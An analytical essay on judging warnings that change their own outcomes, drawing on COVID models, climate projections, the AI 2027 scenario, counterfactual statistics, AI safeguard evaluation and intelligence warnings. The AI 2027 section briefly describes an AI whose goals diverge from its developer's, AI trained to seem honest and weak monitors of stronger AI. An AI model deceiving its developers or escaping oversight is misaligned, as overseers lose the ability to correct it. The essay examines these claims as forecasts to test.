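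But the Edinburgh researchers already knew how many people had died when they found the value that fitted. A stricter test would fix everything about the model in advance and change only the response. The data on that response must come from a source other than the deaths, such as phone location records or surveys of daily contacts. If researchers use the fall in deaths to work out how far people cut their contacts, the model will reproduce that fall automatically. Even a perfect rerun tests the model only with a lockdown, so it supports the no-action figure to the extent that the model works equally well without one.

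### Fifty years of climate projections

Climate scientists can apply this test to decades-old projections. A projection of global warming combines a forecast of emissions, which depend on economies and governments, with a model of how the planet responds. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest.

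They did this in two ways. They first compared the projected warming with the observed warming, and 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with it, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Then they allowed for errors in "forcing", the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. They didn't rerun the old models. Instead they calculated how much warming each projection had per unit of forcing:

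implied warming from doubled CO2 = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Here 3.7 watts per square meter is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988. His "most plausible" scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because forcing grew 27% faster in it than in reality. Since warming is roughly proportional to forcing, dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model was about 21% too sensitive. Hausfather and colleagues found that this remaining gap was within the uncertainty. Hansen's scenario had too much methane and too many halocarbons, partly because governments responded successfully to a different warning by restricting ozone-destroying halocarbons under the Montreal Protocol.

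This adjustment can lower a forecast's score as well as raise it. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. Hansen's middle scenario rose from 0.48 to 0.79, but a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Mitchell had ignored the heat that the oceans absorb, which made his model too sensitive, but this roughly cancelled out his other mistake of leaving out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

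The method works badly when a scenario is very different from reality, and the two kinds of error can't always be separated cleanly. The economist McKitrick (2020), a critic of climate models, makes a similar distinction but describes a step in between, in which a submodel converts emissions into gas concentrations and then into forcing. If that step is wrong, the scientists are responsible for the error in forcing, even if they predicted emissions perfectly.

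### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Epidemic projections are harder to evaluate because more inputs change, and they change faster. In December 2020 American researchers set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain input, such as vaccine uptake, with two values of another, such as how contagious a new variant was. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022.

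They evaluated the scenarios before the models. They discarded the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unforeseen variant became dominant. For the other weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants. This left 292 weeks in which a bad projection was probably due to the models. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks.

In the weeks that remained, the teams' combined projection had 39% to 58% less error than a naive forecast that current levels would continue. But its 95% ranges contained the true number only about 79% of the time, so the teams were still overconfident. They also foresaw only 24% of the periods when numbers rose, which is when a warning matters most.

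Separating the errors helped explain particular failures. The Hub badly missed the timing and size of the 2021 Delta wave, although its scenarios had covered the right range for how contagious Delta was. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behavior when cases were low in early summer.

Choosing the closest scenario is a rough substitute for rerunning the models with observed data, which Howerton and colleagues suggest might be better. If the substitute worked perfectly, the chosen scenarios would always have scored best, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues also lacked adequate data on restrictions and distancing, so they couldn't check the three rounds whose scenarios varied these. Restrictions and distancing are the most important inputs for a self-defeating warning,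 and governments would need to record them during the next epidemic.

### Reading *AI 2027* as a prediction

Some AI scenarios have a similar structure. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and by September 2027 has an AI whose goals conflict with the company's. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In a follow-up, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wrote that it had predicted that the race to build superhuman AI would lead to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

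Axios' *First look* (2026) described the scenario as "predicting dire outcomes from AI development" and did not mention its two endings. The year in the title can also mislead readers. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later.

Still, *AI 2027* can more fairly be read as a prediction than *Report 9* can, because the Imperial team thought inaction was unlikely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they wrote the race ending first. Larsen told Axios in July 2026 that the world was "currently on track" for a frightening status quo. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reader at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, went further and called the race ending the only realistic one. If developers do race and no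 disaster follows, none of them can defend the forecast by saying that its condition wasn't met.

The claims in *AI 2027* therefore need different tests.

| Claim | What it depends on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dated figures for 2025 and 2026, such as revenue and benchmark scores | No choice between the endings | Compare them with what happened |
| AI matches the best human coders at AI research, faster and cheaply, by March 2027 | Growth in computing power and research staff | Rerun the forecast with the actual growth |
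| Superintelligence follows about nine months later | No deliberate slowdown | Start counting when the AI coder arrives, and include any slowdown in the rerun |
| Racing ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power | Developers keep racing | Test the steps in the argument |

The group has started on the first two. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on a test of software repair was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. This points to model error more than scenario error, because the companies had roughly the computing power the group expected but made less progress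 with it.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then did something close to a rerun by entering slower future growth in computing power and staff into a newer model, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is weaker than Hausfather's test because the group graded itself and had changed its model. An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, now grades each claim and publishes the evidence for and against it.

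The early shortfall doesn't settle the timing. The forecasting company FutureSearch had expected slower progress, partly because it expected governments to intervene, but a year later it found many of the scenario's details "scarily close" to reality. Patel reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026) that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

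*AI 2040* could become the next misremembered projection. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. If the two governments make such a deal, 2030 will probably pass without superintelligence, and someone will quote that date as a failed forecast. A fair critic would instead ask how much progress researchers made with the computing power the deal allowed, and what that implies for a world without the limit.

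No rerun of this kind can test the claim about extinction, because nobody has a tested model for estimating the chance of catastrophe from the speed of a race. Researchers can still check some steps of the argument without a race. One is that training rewards AI systems for seeming honest, so they learn goals that their developers didn't intend. Another is that weaker AI systems can't reliably monitor stronger ones. If experiments showed that either step was false, the race ending would become less believable even if no company ever raced. But if governments slowed the race and everyone survived, that would be very little evidence against that ending.

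## How can the harm averted by a response be estimated?

The harm averted is a difference between two outcomes, and researchers can observe only one of them. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, the results that the same people or places would have under each possible response. Suppose a town hears that a flu epidemic is coming and closes its schools. Call the number of deaths with the closure Y(1) and the number without it Y(0). Then:

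harm averted = Y(0) − Y(1)

If the schools close and 10 people die, Y(1) is 10. Researchers have to infer Y(0), the number who would have died had the schools stayed open, from other towns or a model, and they can usually estimate only its average over many places.

Anyone estimating the harm a response averted also has to specify the alternative to that response. In a 2021 blog post, *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that a lockdown has an effect only in comparison with some alternative. If frightened parents would have kept their children at home anyway, an order to close a town's schools averted few deaths, even if keeping the children at home averted many. Someone evaluating the order should compare the town with one that heard the warning but got no order, while someone evaluating the warning should compare it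 with one that never heard the warning.

### Difference-in-differences

The most common method in the social sciences requires only four numbers. In an invented example, North County closes its schools during a flu epidemic and South County doesn't.

| Weekly hospital admissions | Before the closure | Three weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (schools closed) | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| South (schools open) | 80 | 160 | +80 |

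Weekly admissions rose from 100 to 130 in North and by 80 in South. If admissions in North would also have risen by 80 without the closure, they would have reached 180, so the closure averted 50 weekly admissions even though admissions there rose. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, the change in one group minus the change in the other.

The key assumption, called "parallel trends", is that without the response, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) stress in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that nobody can test this directly, because it concerns an outcome that never happened. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the response and whether they differ in ways that could affect the outcome, such as poverty. The assumption can also hold for absolute changes but fail for percentages.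 Flu spreads by multiplying, and admissions in South doubled. If admissions in North would also have doubled without the closure, they would have reached 200, and the closure averted 70 admissions rather than 50.

The parallel-trends assumption often fails because governments choose when to respond. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* (2024) notes that policymakers introduced restrictions in reaction to case numbers. If North closed its schools because its outbreak was growing faster, the estimate of 50 is too low. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the speed of the outbreak, affects both the response and the outcome and so makes the association between them misleading. Gelman adds that the direction of the bias is hard to guess. A government may lock down because people are ignoring the disease, or because they are already scared and want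 everyone to stay at home at the same time.

Two further assumptions matter especially for warnings. The first is that nobody responds early. If parents in North kept their children at home as soon as they heard the warning, the "before" figure already includes part of the response, so the researcher should count the response as starting at the warning. The second is that the response in one place doesn't affect the other. If closing North's schools also slowed the spread in South, the method underestimates the benefit. This kind of spillover is one reason Italy was a poor comparison group for Y2K.

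Baker and colleagues use a teaching example about Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes, which many states expanded in 2014. That year the death rate among adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 3.7 per 100,000 in those states, but by 6.3 in states that had not expanded it. The expansion therefore appears to have averted 2.6 deaths per 100,000 adults, although deaths rose. The standard error was 1.5, so the data are also compatible with no effect. If every county counts equally regardless of population, the estimate changes to an increase of 0.1 deaths per 100,000. The answer can be this uncertain even with data from 2,200 counties.

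### Synthetic control and staggered adoption

When only one place responds and no other place closely resembles it, researchers can build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of places that didn't respond. They choose the weights so that the mix matches the responding place's history before the response, then use what happens to the mix afterwards as an estimate of Y(0). The German city of Jena required masks in shops and on public transport in April 2020, about three weeks before most of the country. Economists compared it with a mix of other German districts and concluded that compulsory masks slowed the growth of reported infections by nearly half.

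The method assumes that a mix that matched Jena before the rule would have kept matching it without the rule, and that nothing else changed in Jena at the same time. With one city, a single outbreak in a care home could distort the result. Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, also object that the study's design seems unable to detect any harm from masks.

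When many places respond at different times, a pattern called staggered adoption, those that haven't yet responded can serve as comparisons for those that have. For example, 22 states expanded Medicaid in 2014, three in 2015 and two in 2016, while ten still hadn't by 2024. The comparisons are valid only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the response, and researchers can't treat places that have already responded as untouched.

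For many years, standard regressions compared places that had just started responding with places that had started earlier. Imagine that town A starts a flood defense program that prevents 10 injuries in its first year and 30 in its second. Town B starts the same program a year later and prevents 10. Between the two years, injuries fall by 10 in B and by 20 in A. A researcher who uses A as the comparison for B will conclude that B's program caused 10 injuries. Baker and colleagues warn that such comparisons can give estimates the wrong sign, and recommend basing every estimate on comparisons with places whose response didn't change.

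### Randomized trials of one link

A randomized trial avoids confounding because it assigns the response at random. Researchers can't randomize the whole world's response to a warning, but they can often test one step between the warning and the harm. During the pandemic, masks were one of the few measures they could randomly assign to individuals.

In a Danish trial in 2020, researchers advised about 3,000 people to wear masks outside the home and gave a similar group no such advice. After a month, 1.8% of the first group and 2.1% of the second had been infected. The difference could have been due to chance, and the data were compatible with anything from a large benefit to a modest harm. The statistician Seth Flaxman complained, in comments that Gelman published, that people had treated this inconclusive result as proof that masks don't work.

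The trial also measured only how well masks protect the wearer. To estimate deaths averted, researchers need figures for the other steps between a warning and its effect on deaths. If masks cut the wearer's risk by 20%, and a warning persuades an extra 60% of people to wear them, infections initially fall by 12%. That calculation assumes that masks work as well outside the trial as in it, that the people persuaded face an average risk, and that masks protect only the wearer.

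### Three million deaths in Europe

When every place responds at almost the same time, researchers have no comparison group and may have to simulate what would have happened without the response. By 4 May 2020, about 130,000 people had died of COVID-19 in 11 European countries. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) estimated that government measures had averted another 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million).

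Flaxman and colleagues worked backwards from daily deaths to infections, using an assumed fatality rate and the usual delay between infection and death. From the infections they estimated R, the average number of people each case infects. The model allowed R to change only on days when a government introduced one of five measures, from encouraging social distancing to lockdown. Each measure had the same proportional effect everywhere, except that the last one introduced in each country could have an extra, country-specific effect. In the fitted model, R fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, and lockdown alone cut it by 81%. To estimate the deaths averted, they simulated the epidemic with R fixed at its starting value and subtracted the fitted model's death toll from the simulated one.

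The 11 countries had about 375 million inhabitants, and in the model about 1% of infected people die, so over three million deaths by early May would mean that most of the population had already caught the virus. This could happen only if people carried on as usual while hundreds of thousands died around them. Flaxman and colleagues called the scenario "illustrative only" and said that R would have fallen somewhat without government action, which biases the estimate upward. They also left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, which biases it downward.

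Others used the figure less cautiously. *The coronavirus response*, an article on the influence of pandemic models, reports that the Belgian state cited the research in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. Supporting that claim requires comparing the policy with a baseline in which Belgians respond voluntarily. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (2023) tested three methods on American data and found that those without an explicit comparison group tended to overestimate the effect of government measures, because people were changing their behavior at the same time.

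### Did lockdown deserve the credit?

Critics who reran the original code objected mainly to the claim about lockdown. Sweden never had a lockdown, and its last measure in the model was a ban on public events. The model estimated that this ban cut R by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. It seems unlikely that banning events would work as well as a lockdown only in the one country without a lockdown. The critics suspected that the model attributed most of the fall in R to whichever measure came last. They tested this by changing which Swedish measure counted as last, and the large effect moved to the new one.

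Small decisions about definitions could cause such a change. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and a modeler could reasonably use either date. The critics agreed that the measures together had slowed the virus, but thought the data could not show how much each had contributed, because governments had introduced them so close together.

Wood and colleagues also object that the model keeps R constant after lockdown, when in reality it should dip and then partly recover. At first, most infected people are at home and soon run out of relatives to infect, so R dips. Key workers continue to infect each other, and R recovers as they make up a growing share of cases. When Wood refitted the model for England with a smooth curve for R, it showed infections already falling before lockdown. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their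 symptoms had started also pointed to an earlier peak.

In country after country, deaths rose until the government imposed a lockdown, then fell. Wood and colleagues argue that this pattern was inevitable, whether or not lockdowns turned the epidemics around, because governments lock down only while things are getting worse and every wave eventually ends. Deaths also lag infections by weeks, so they can still be rising after an earlier measure has worked.

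Bhatt, Flaxman and others from the original team defended their finding later that year in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). They first let R vary from day to day without giving the model the start dates of any measures, then checked which measures best explained the changes in R. Lockdown still had the largest effect, even when they allowed for people's movements, and movement data alone explained R much less well than the measures did.

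This answers the complaint that R could change only on the dates of government measures, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. The measures were just as close together in the new analysis, and movement data don't show whether people had stopped shaking hands. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged that unobserved changes in behavior might confound the results. Flaxman told Gelman in January 2021 that the effects of later lockdowns, such as Ireland's, were visible "with the naked eye". Later lockdowns are better evidence because governments imposed them at more varied times, but Wood's objection still applies to conclusions drawn from looking at a graph of cases.

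The dispute about lockdown has little effect on the figure of 3.1 million. That total depends on the starting value of R and the fatality rate, and it would be almost the same if school closures had caused the whole fall in transmission. It is much more sensitive to what people would have done without orders and to how much they differ from one another. Wood and colleagues argue that the most sociable and susceptible people catch a virus first, which slows its later spread. If R starts at 3.8, their formula gives a final infection rate of about 98% when everyone is alike and about 58% with the variation they cite for England.

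Sweden provides a rough check on the estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted. Another Imperial College model had projected about 35,000 deaths there in the first wave if the whole population practiced social distancing without a full lockdown, and fewer than 6,000 people died. Swedes may have cut their contacts more than that scenario assumed, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the 3.1 million is best read as a high estimate of the deaths averted by everything people did, including what they did out of fear as deaths mounted. Government orders probably averted far fewer deaths, and the modelers' warnings fewer still.

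### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

Simulation works better when scientists understand the threat well and people's fears don't affect it. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which governments never restricted chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy ozone, and production grew by 3% a year. The model linked atmospheric chemistry to temperature and winds. This link matters because ozone warms the air by absorbing sunlight, so losing it changes the circulation, which can destroy still more ozone.

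In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The ozone hole that in reality appears over Antarctica each spring becomes a year-round loss at both poles. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years, as the air becomes cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin has more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes. In the real world, with the Montreal Protocol, global ozone is only a few percent below its 1980 level.

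This is strong evidence against the view that the ozone warnings were a false alarm. Laboratory experiments had established the chemistry, and scientists could observe the same reactions over Antarctica. The counterfactual's economic assumptions are weaker. Over 80 years, growth of 3% a year multiplies production almost elevenfold, but growth of 2% multiplies it only about fivefold. Governments also probably wouldn't have done nothing for decades as the ozone disappeared, and without the 1987 treaty they might have agreed on a later one. The simulation assumes that nobody ever acts, so it overstates what the 1987 treaty achieved.

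Newman and colleagues estimated ozone and radiation, not illness. A count of the skin cancers averted would also need assumptions about how much time people would have spent in the sun and whether they would have worn hats.

### Comparison groups for AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a measure that makes a system harder to misuse or less likely to cause harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with fraud. Its effects are hard to estimate, partly because companies often release a model in most of the world at once, so no region remains without it for long. The worst events are also rare. If safeguards halve the rate of catastrophic attacks from one every ten years to one every twenty, the chance of five years without such an attack rises only from 61% to 78%. Five years without an attack would therefore be only about 1.3 times as likely if the safeguards work as if they have no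 effect.

Researchers can learn more from common, less serious harms such as phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords. Developers add filters to different products at different dates, so researchers can compare the change in phishing on a chatbot that gains a filter with the change on one that doesn't, a method called difference-in-differences. This overestimates the filter's benefit if criminals switch chatbots. Suppose they write 1,000 phishing messages a week with each of two chatbots. After one developer adds a filter, they write 400 a week with that chatbot and 1,500 with the other. The method gives a reduction of 1,100 messages, although the total has fallen by only 100. If the first developer also tells the second which accounts to ban, phishing can fall on both chatbots, and the comparison can then make the filter look less useful than it is.

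The best protection against this error is to measure the total harm as well as the harm from each product. Banks could record fraud losses, and researchers could check whether those losses fall when several developers tighten their filters. They could similarly compare elections over time, such as those of 2024 with the American midterms of 2026.

Researchers can also compare misuse of models with and without safeguards, since anyone can download some models and remove their safeguards. But someone planning a crime has a reason to choose the unprotected model, so a higher rate of misuse there doesn't show what the safeguards would have prevented. A developer introducing a filter gradually could solve this problem by choosing at random which accounts get it first and comparing them with the accounts still waiting. Such a delay would be reasonable for a safeguard against spam but reckless for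 one against biological weapons.

Most of these studies depend on the developers, who hold the records of what users asked, which requests the filters blocked and when the filters changed. Developers also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Outside researchers could do much more if developers published a dated list of changes to their safeguards and gave independent auditors access to the underlying records.

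### Why blocked attempts overstate the harm averted

Developers can easily count the requests that their filters block, but that count can be far from the number of harms averted. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests for help with a cyberattack in a year.

| Step | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Blocked requests | 10,000 |
| Requests with a harmful purpose, after removing students, security professionals and journalists | 1,000 |
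| People behind them, at five attempts each | 200 |
| Successful attacks if the chatbot had helped (5% of them) | 10 |
| Successful attacks despite the block, using other tools (3% of them) | 6 |
| Attacks averted | 4 |

The filter averted four attacks, not 10,000. The last step is the most important and the hardest to measure, because it requires knowing what the same people would do both with and without the filter. Randomized trials can help estimate the difference by measuring uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond other available tools.

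The count also misses people who never tried because they expected a refusal, and harmful requests that got through. A fall in blocked attempts might mean that criminals have given up, moved to another product or learned to evade the filter. The count doesn't measure severity either. If one of the four averted attacks would have shut down a hospital, it could matter more than the other three together. To estimate the harm averted, a developer would have to take a random sample of blocked requests, find out as far as possible who made them and what those people did next, and compare them with similar requests that the filter let through.

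## Why are successful intelligence warnings judged as failures?

Unlike a virus, an army can call off an attack when it learns that its target is preparing. Suppose analysts see tanks gathering at a border and predict an invasion, so their government calls up its reserves. The enemy realizes it has lost the advantage of surprise and sends the tanks home. The analysts were right, but to anyone who can't see the enemy's plans, they seem to have panicked over a military exercise.

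The historian Avi Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, studied Israel's failure to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria that began the Yom Kippur War in October 1973. He pointed out that if an attacker loses surprise and cancels the attack, the intelligence services have succeeded, but their prediction turns out false, which discredits them. The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, quoted Shlaim alongside a story about the opposite error. A British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 reputedly boasted that he had denied every year that war was coming and had been "only wrong twice". He was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars. Counting correct predictions would rank him above an analyst whose warning prevented a war.

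An enemy that sees the response may also postpone its attack or choose another target. It may even become more likely to attack. Before the October war, Israeli leaders worried that calling up reserves could encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war, which would have made the warning partly self-fulfilling. CIA's *Strategic Warning* notes that the date of an attack is often the hardest thing to judge. If analysts predict war in May and it comes in October, they may have misread the enemy's plans, or their warning may have delayed the attack by five months.

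### What makes a warning successful?

Betts was mainly answering people who thought better organization could prevent surprise attacks. He argued that the evidence is usually ambiguous and that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, so a disaster doesn't prove that the analysts failed. He also thought most proposed remedies would create new problems. For example, an agency that always reported the worst case would rarely miss an attack, but its readers would soon ignore it.

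In *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, Chan (1979) argued against judging warnings by accuracy alone, without considering the policies they served. He also cautioned that case studies written after the event are biased. One likely reason is that historians start with a surprise attack and search the files for signals that pointed to it. They seldom search for the same signals in years when nothing happened, and they may never study an attack that the enemy cancelled.

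Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, finds that researchers still mostly study single failures, partly because successes are less visible and often remain secret. She quotes a 1994 remark that most successful warnings look like false alarms. She proposes grading a warning by degrees on whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the warning reached people who could act, and whether those people took it seriously.

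This lets a warning succeed whether or not the attack happens. But if no attack comes, the first question is as hard to answer as before, and an agency could have promptly delivered a mistaken warning to leaders who believed it. Waiting for certainty doesn't solve the problem, because a warning early enough to be useful will usually come when the tanks might still only be on exercise. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War to argue that leaders who count on an unambiguous warning put their countries in danger.

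### Did Israel deter an Egyptian attack in May 1973?

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this "the conception". In the usual account, as Shalom (2024) describes it, Egypt knew Israel was stronger and feared a crushing defeat. But in April 1973 Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter jets arrived in Egypt, giving it some ability to strike deep inside Israel. Israel revised its war plans and called up some of its reserves, and no war came that spring.

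Many people in Israel and the West concluded that these measures had deterred an attack. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this. It cites minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings to argue that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, that their preparations were for the medium and long term, and that they called up the reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. It also cites Egyptian memoirs to argue that Egypt was not about to attack.

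On another account, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt did intend to attack in May but agreed to wait because his Syrian ally, Hafez al-Assad, needed several months to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, the analysts who took the threat seriously were right about Sadat, but their warning was not self-defeating, because Sadat delayed the attack for Syria's sake and not in response to the warning.

The minutes are good evidence of what Israeli leaders believed, since officials wrote them at the time, but they can't show what Egypt planned. Egyptian officers might even have seen Israel mobilize for a parade, thought it was preparing for war, and backed down. In that case Israel would have deterred them by accident, and the warning would deserve no credit. The Egyptian memoirs do discuss Egypt's plans, but the people who wrote them had a reason not to admit that Israel had frightened them. Deterrence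 still looks like the weakest of the three explanations, because it requires both that Egypt planned to attack in May and that it dropped the plan because of Israel.

### How the false alarm affected October

In May 1973, the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it did that October. According to Betts, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility when no war came in May, and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. Betts learned this from another scholar in a private communication, so it is secondhand, but it fits the other evidence. The Egyptian build-up that autumn resembled the one in May, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*. Sadat had also called 1971 the "Year of Decision" and then done nothing, and he made more threats in 1972. By 1973, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*,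 Israeli analysts thought he was crying wolf.

Egypt and Syria encouraged this. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), an Israeli army investigation after the war found that they had known how much Israel relied on their fear and had supplied plenty of false information about it. American agencies made a similar error. Cohen and Davis (2012), in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, write that Washington had much intelligence pointing to an attack but assumed until the end that Israel's superiority would prevent one.

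The false alarm was probably only one cause of the failure. In a remark quoted by The Washington Institute, Mordechai Gazit, a senior official under Prime Minister Golda Meir, blamed the generals' complete trust in the standing army. Israel's government had directed the army that spring to prepare for war by the end of the summer, so it had not simply concluded that Egypt was bluffing. The army ignored the directive when the time came.

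The lack of an attack in May was a poor reason to relax. If the Israeli measures had prevented one, it made sense to repeat them in October. If Egypt had never planned to attack in May, only slight skepticism was reasonable. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, someone who starts with no idea how often such threats end in war and then sees one pass without war should put the chance of war at the next threat at one in three. Counting Sadat's threats of 1971 and 1972 lowers it to one in five, which is still high.

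### American disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States published much of what it knew about the Russian plans. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* recounts that the director of the CIA also flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. Russia's decision to invade anyway is a useful caution about 1973, because it shows that an attacker can lose much of its surprise and still go ahead.

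Ikani counts the warning as a success because the analysts foresaw the invasion of Ukraine in detail and the Biden administration believed them. The Cipher Brief agrees, but argues that the policy response didn't match the warning's urgency. France and Germany were not convinced, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ikani attributes their doubt largely to the memory of Iraq, where American agencies had reported weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and to American surprise at the fall of Kabul a few months earlier.

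The United States got credit for forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine only because its warning failed to prevent it. If Vladimir Putin had called off the invasion because of the American disclosures, the French and German governments would probably have remembered them as another intelligence failure like the one before the Iraq war.

A narrower part of the warning may have been self-defeating. American officials announced that Russia was planning to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading, possibly with a graphic video in which actors would play mourners. The video never appeared. Some people say the disclosure had made it useless, but the intelligence could also have been wrong, or Russian planners could have dropped the idea for their own reasons. Moscow also had other pretexts, including a false claim of genocide in eastern Ukraine. The disclosure didn't prevent the invasion,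 so any benefit must have been something else, such as more foreign governments rejecting Russia's story.

### What evidence could settle these disputes?

The best evidence would be an attack order that the enemy issued before the alert and cancelled after it, along with minutes that explain why. Egyptian records could distinguish between the three explanations for May 1973.

| | Israel deterred Egypt | Egypt waited for Syria | Egypt had no plan for May |
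|---|---|---|---|
| Preparations for a May attack | Begun, then stopped | Begun, then stopped | None |
| When the plan changed | After Egypt noticed the Israeli measures | When Syria asked for a delay | It didn't change |
| Reason given in private | Loss of surprise or fear of defeat | Syria's need for time | None needed |

An agency that is still intercepting messages may catch the order to stand down, which shows the sequence of events but often not the reason for the order. Memoirs usually explain the decision, but not always truthfully.

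Such evidence probably settles few disputes, and usually slowly, though nobody seems to have counted. The quickest answers come from occupation, which gives one side access to the other's records, but few disputes about a warning end that way. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its inspectors could search the sites, read captured documents and question officials, and within two years they established that there were no stockpiles of banned weapons.

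Evidence from archives takes longer to emerge. Some Israeli documents about the 1973 failure became public only in 2012. King Hussein of Jordan had secretly warned Israel shortly before the war, and accounts published after his death in 1999, some drawing on his personal papers, gave a clearer picture of what he knew. Brookings' *Enigma* explains that Egypt and Syria had excluded him from their most sensitive talks, but Jordan had recruited the commander of a Syrian army division. Historians have far more reason to search for evidence about a war that took place than about an attack that never came. The files that matter for the Russian video are in Moscow.

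### Blame for false alarms and for misses

Politicians judge intelligence agencies before the archives open. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers describe "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed American agencies for failing to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency blamed for missing a threat starts to warn more readily. This produces false alarms and a reputation for crying wolf, so the agency becomes more reluctant to warn and eventually misses another threat. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) summarizes the rule that agencies learn as "don't make the last mistake".

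Neither change makes an agency better at recognizing threats. Imagine 100 military build-ups, of which 10 are preparations for a real attack.

| | Planned attacks it warns of | Planned attacks it misses | Harmless build-ups it warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that warns readily | 9 | 1 | 45 |
| Agency that warns reluctantly | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| More skilled agency | 9 | 1 | 9 |

In the standard model of signal detection, the first two agencies are equally skilled and differ only in how much evidence they need before they warn. Tetlock and Mellers want critics to stop pushing agencies back and forth between the first two rows and instead help them reach the third.

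Self-defeating warnings make the record look even worse. Suppose governments respond to every warning, and the response leads enemies to cancel two-thirds of the planned attacks that were detected. The agency that warns readily issues 54 warnings, but only three attacks follow them. Critics count 51 false alarms, although only 45 of the warnings were wrong. The agency detected nine of the ten attacks that enemies planned, or 90%, but only three of the four that took place, or 75%. If the response had stopped all nine detected attacks, the agency's record would show 54 false alarms and one surprise attack.

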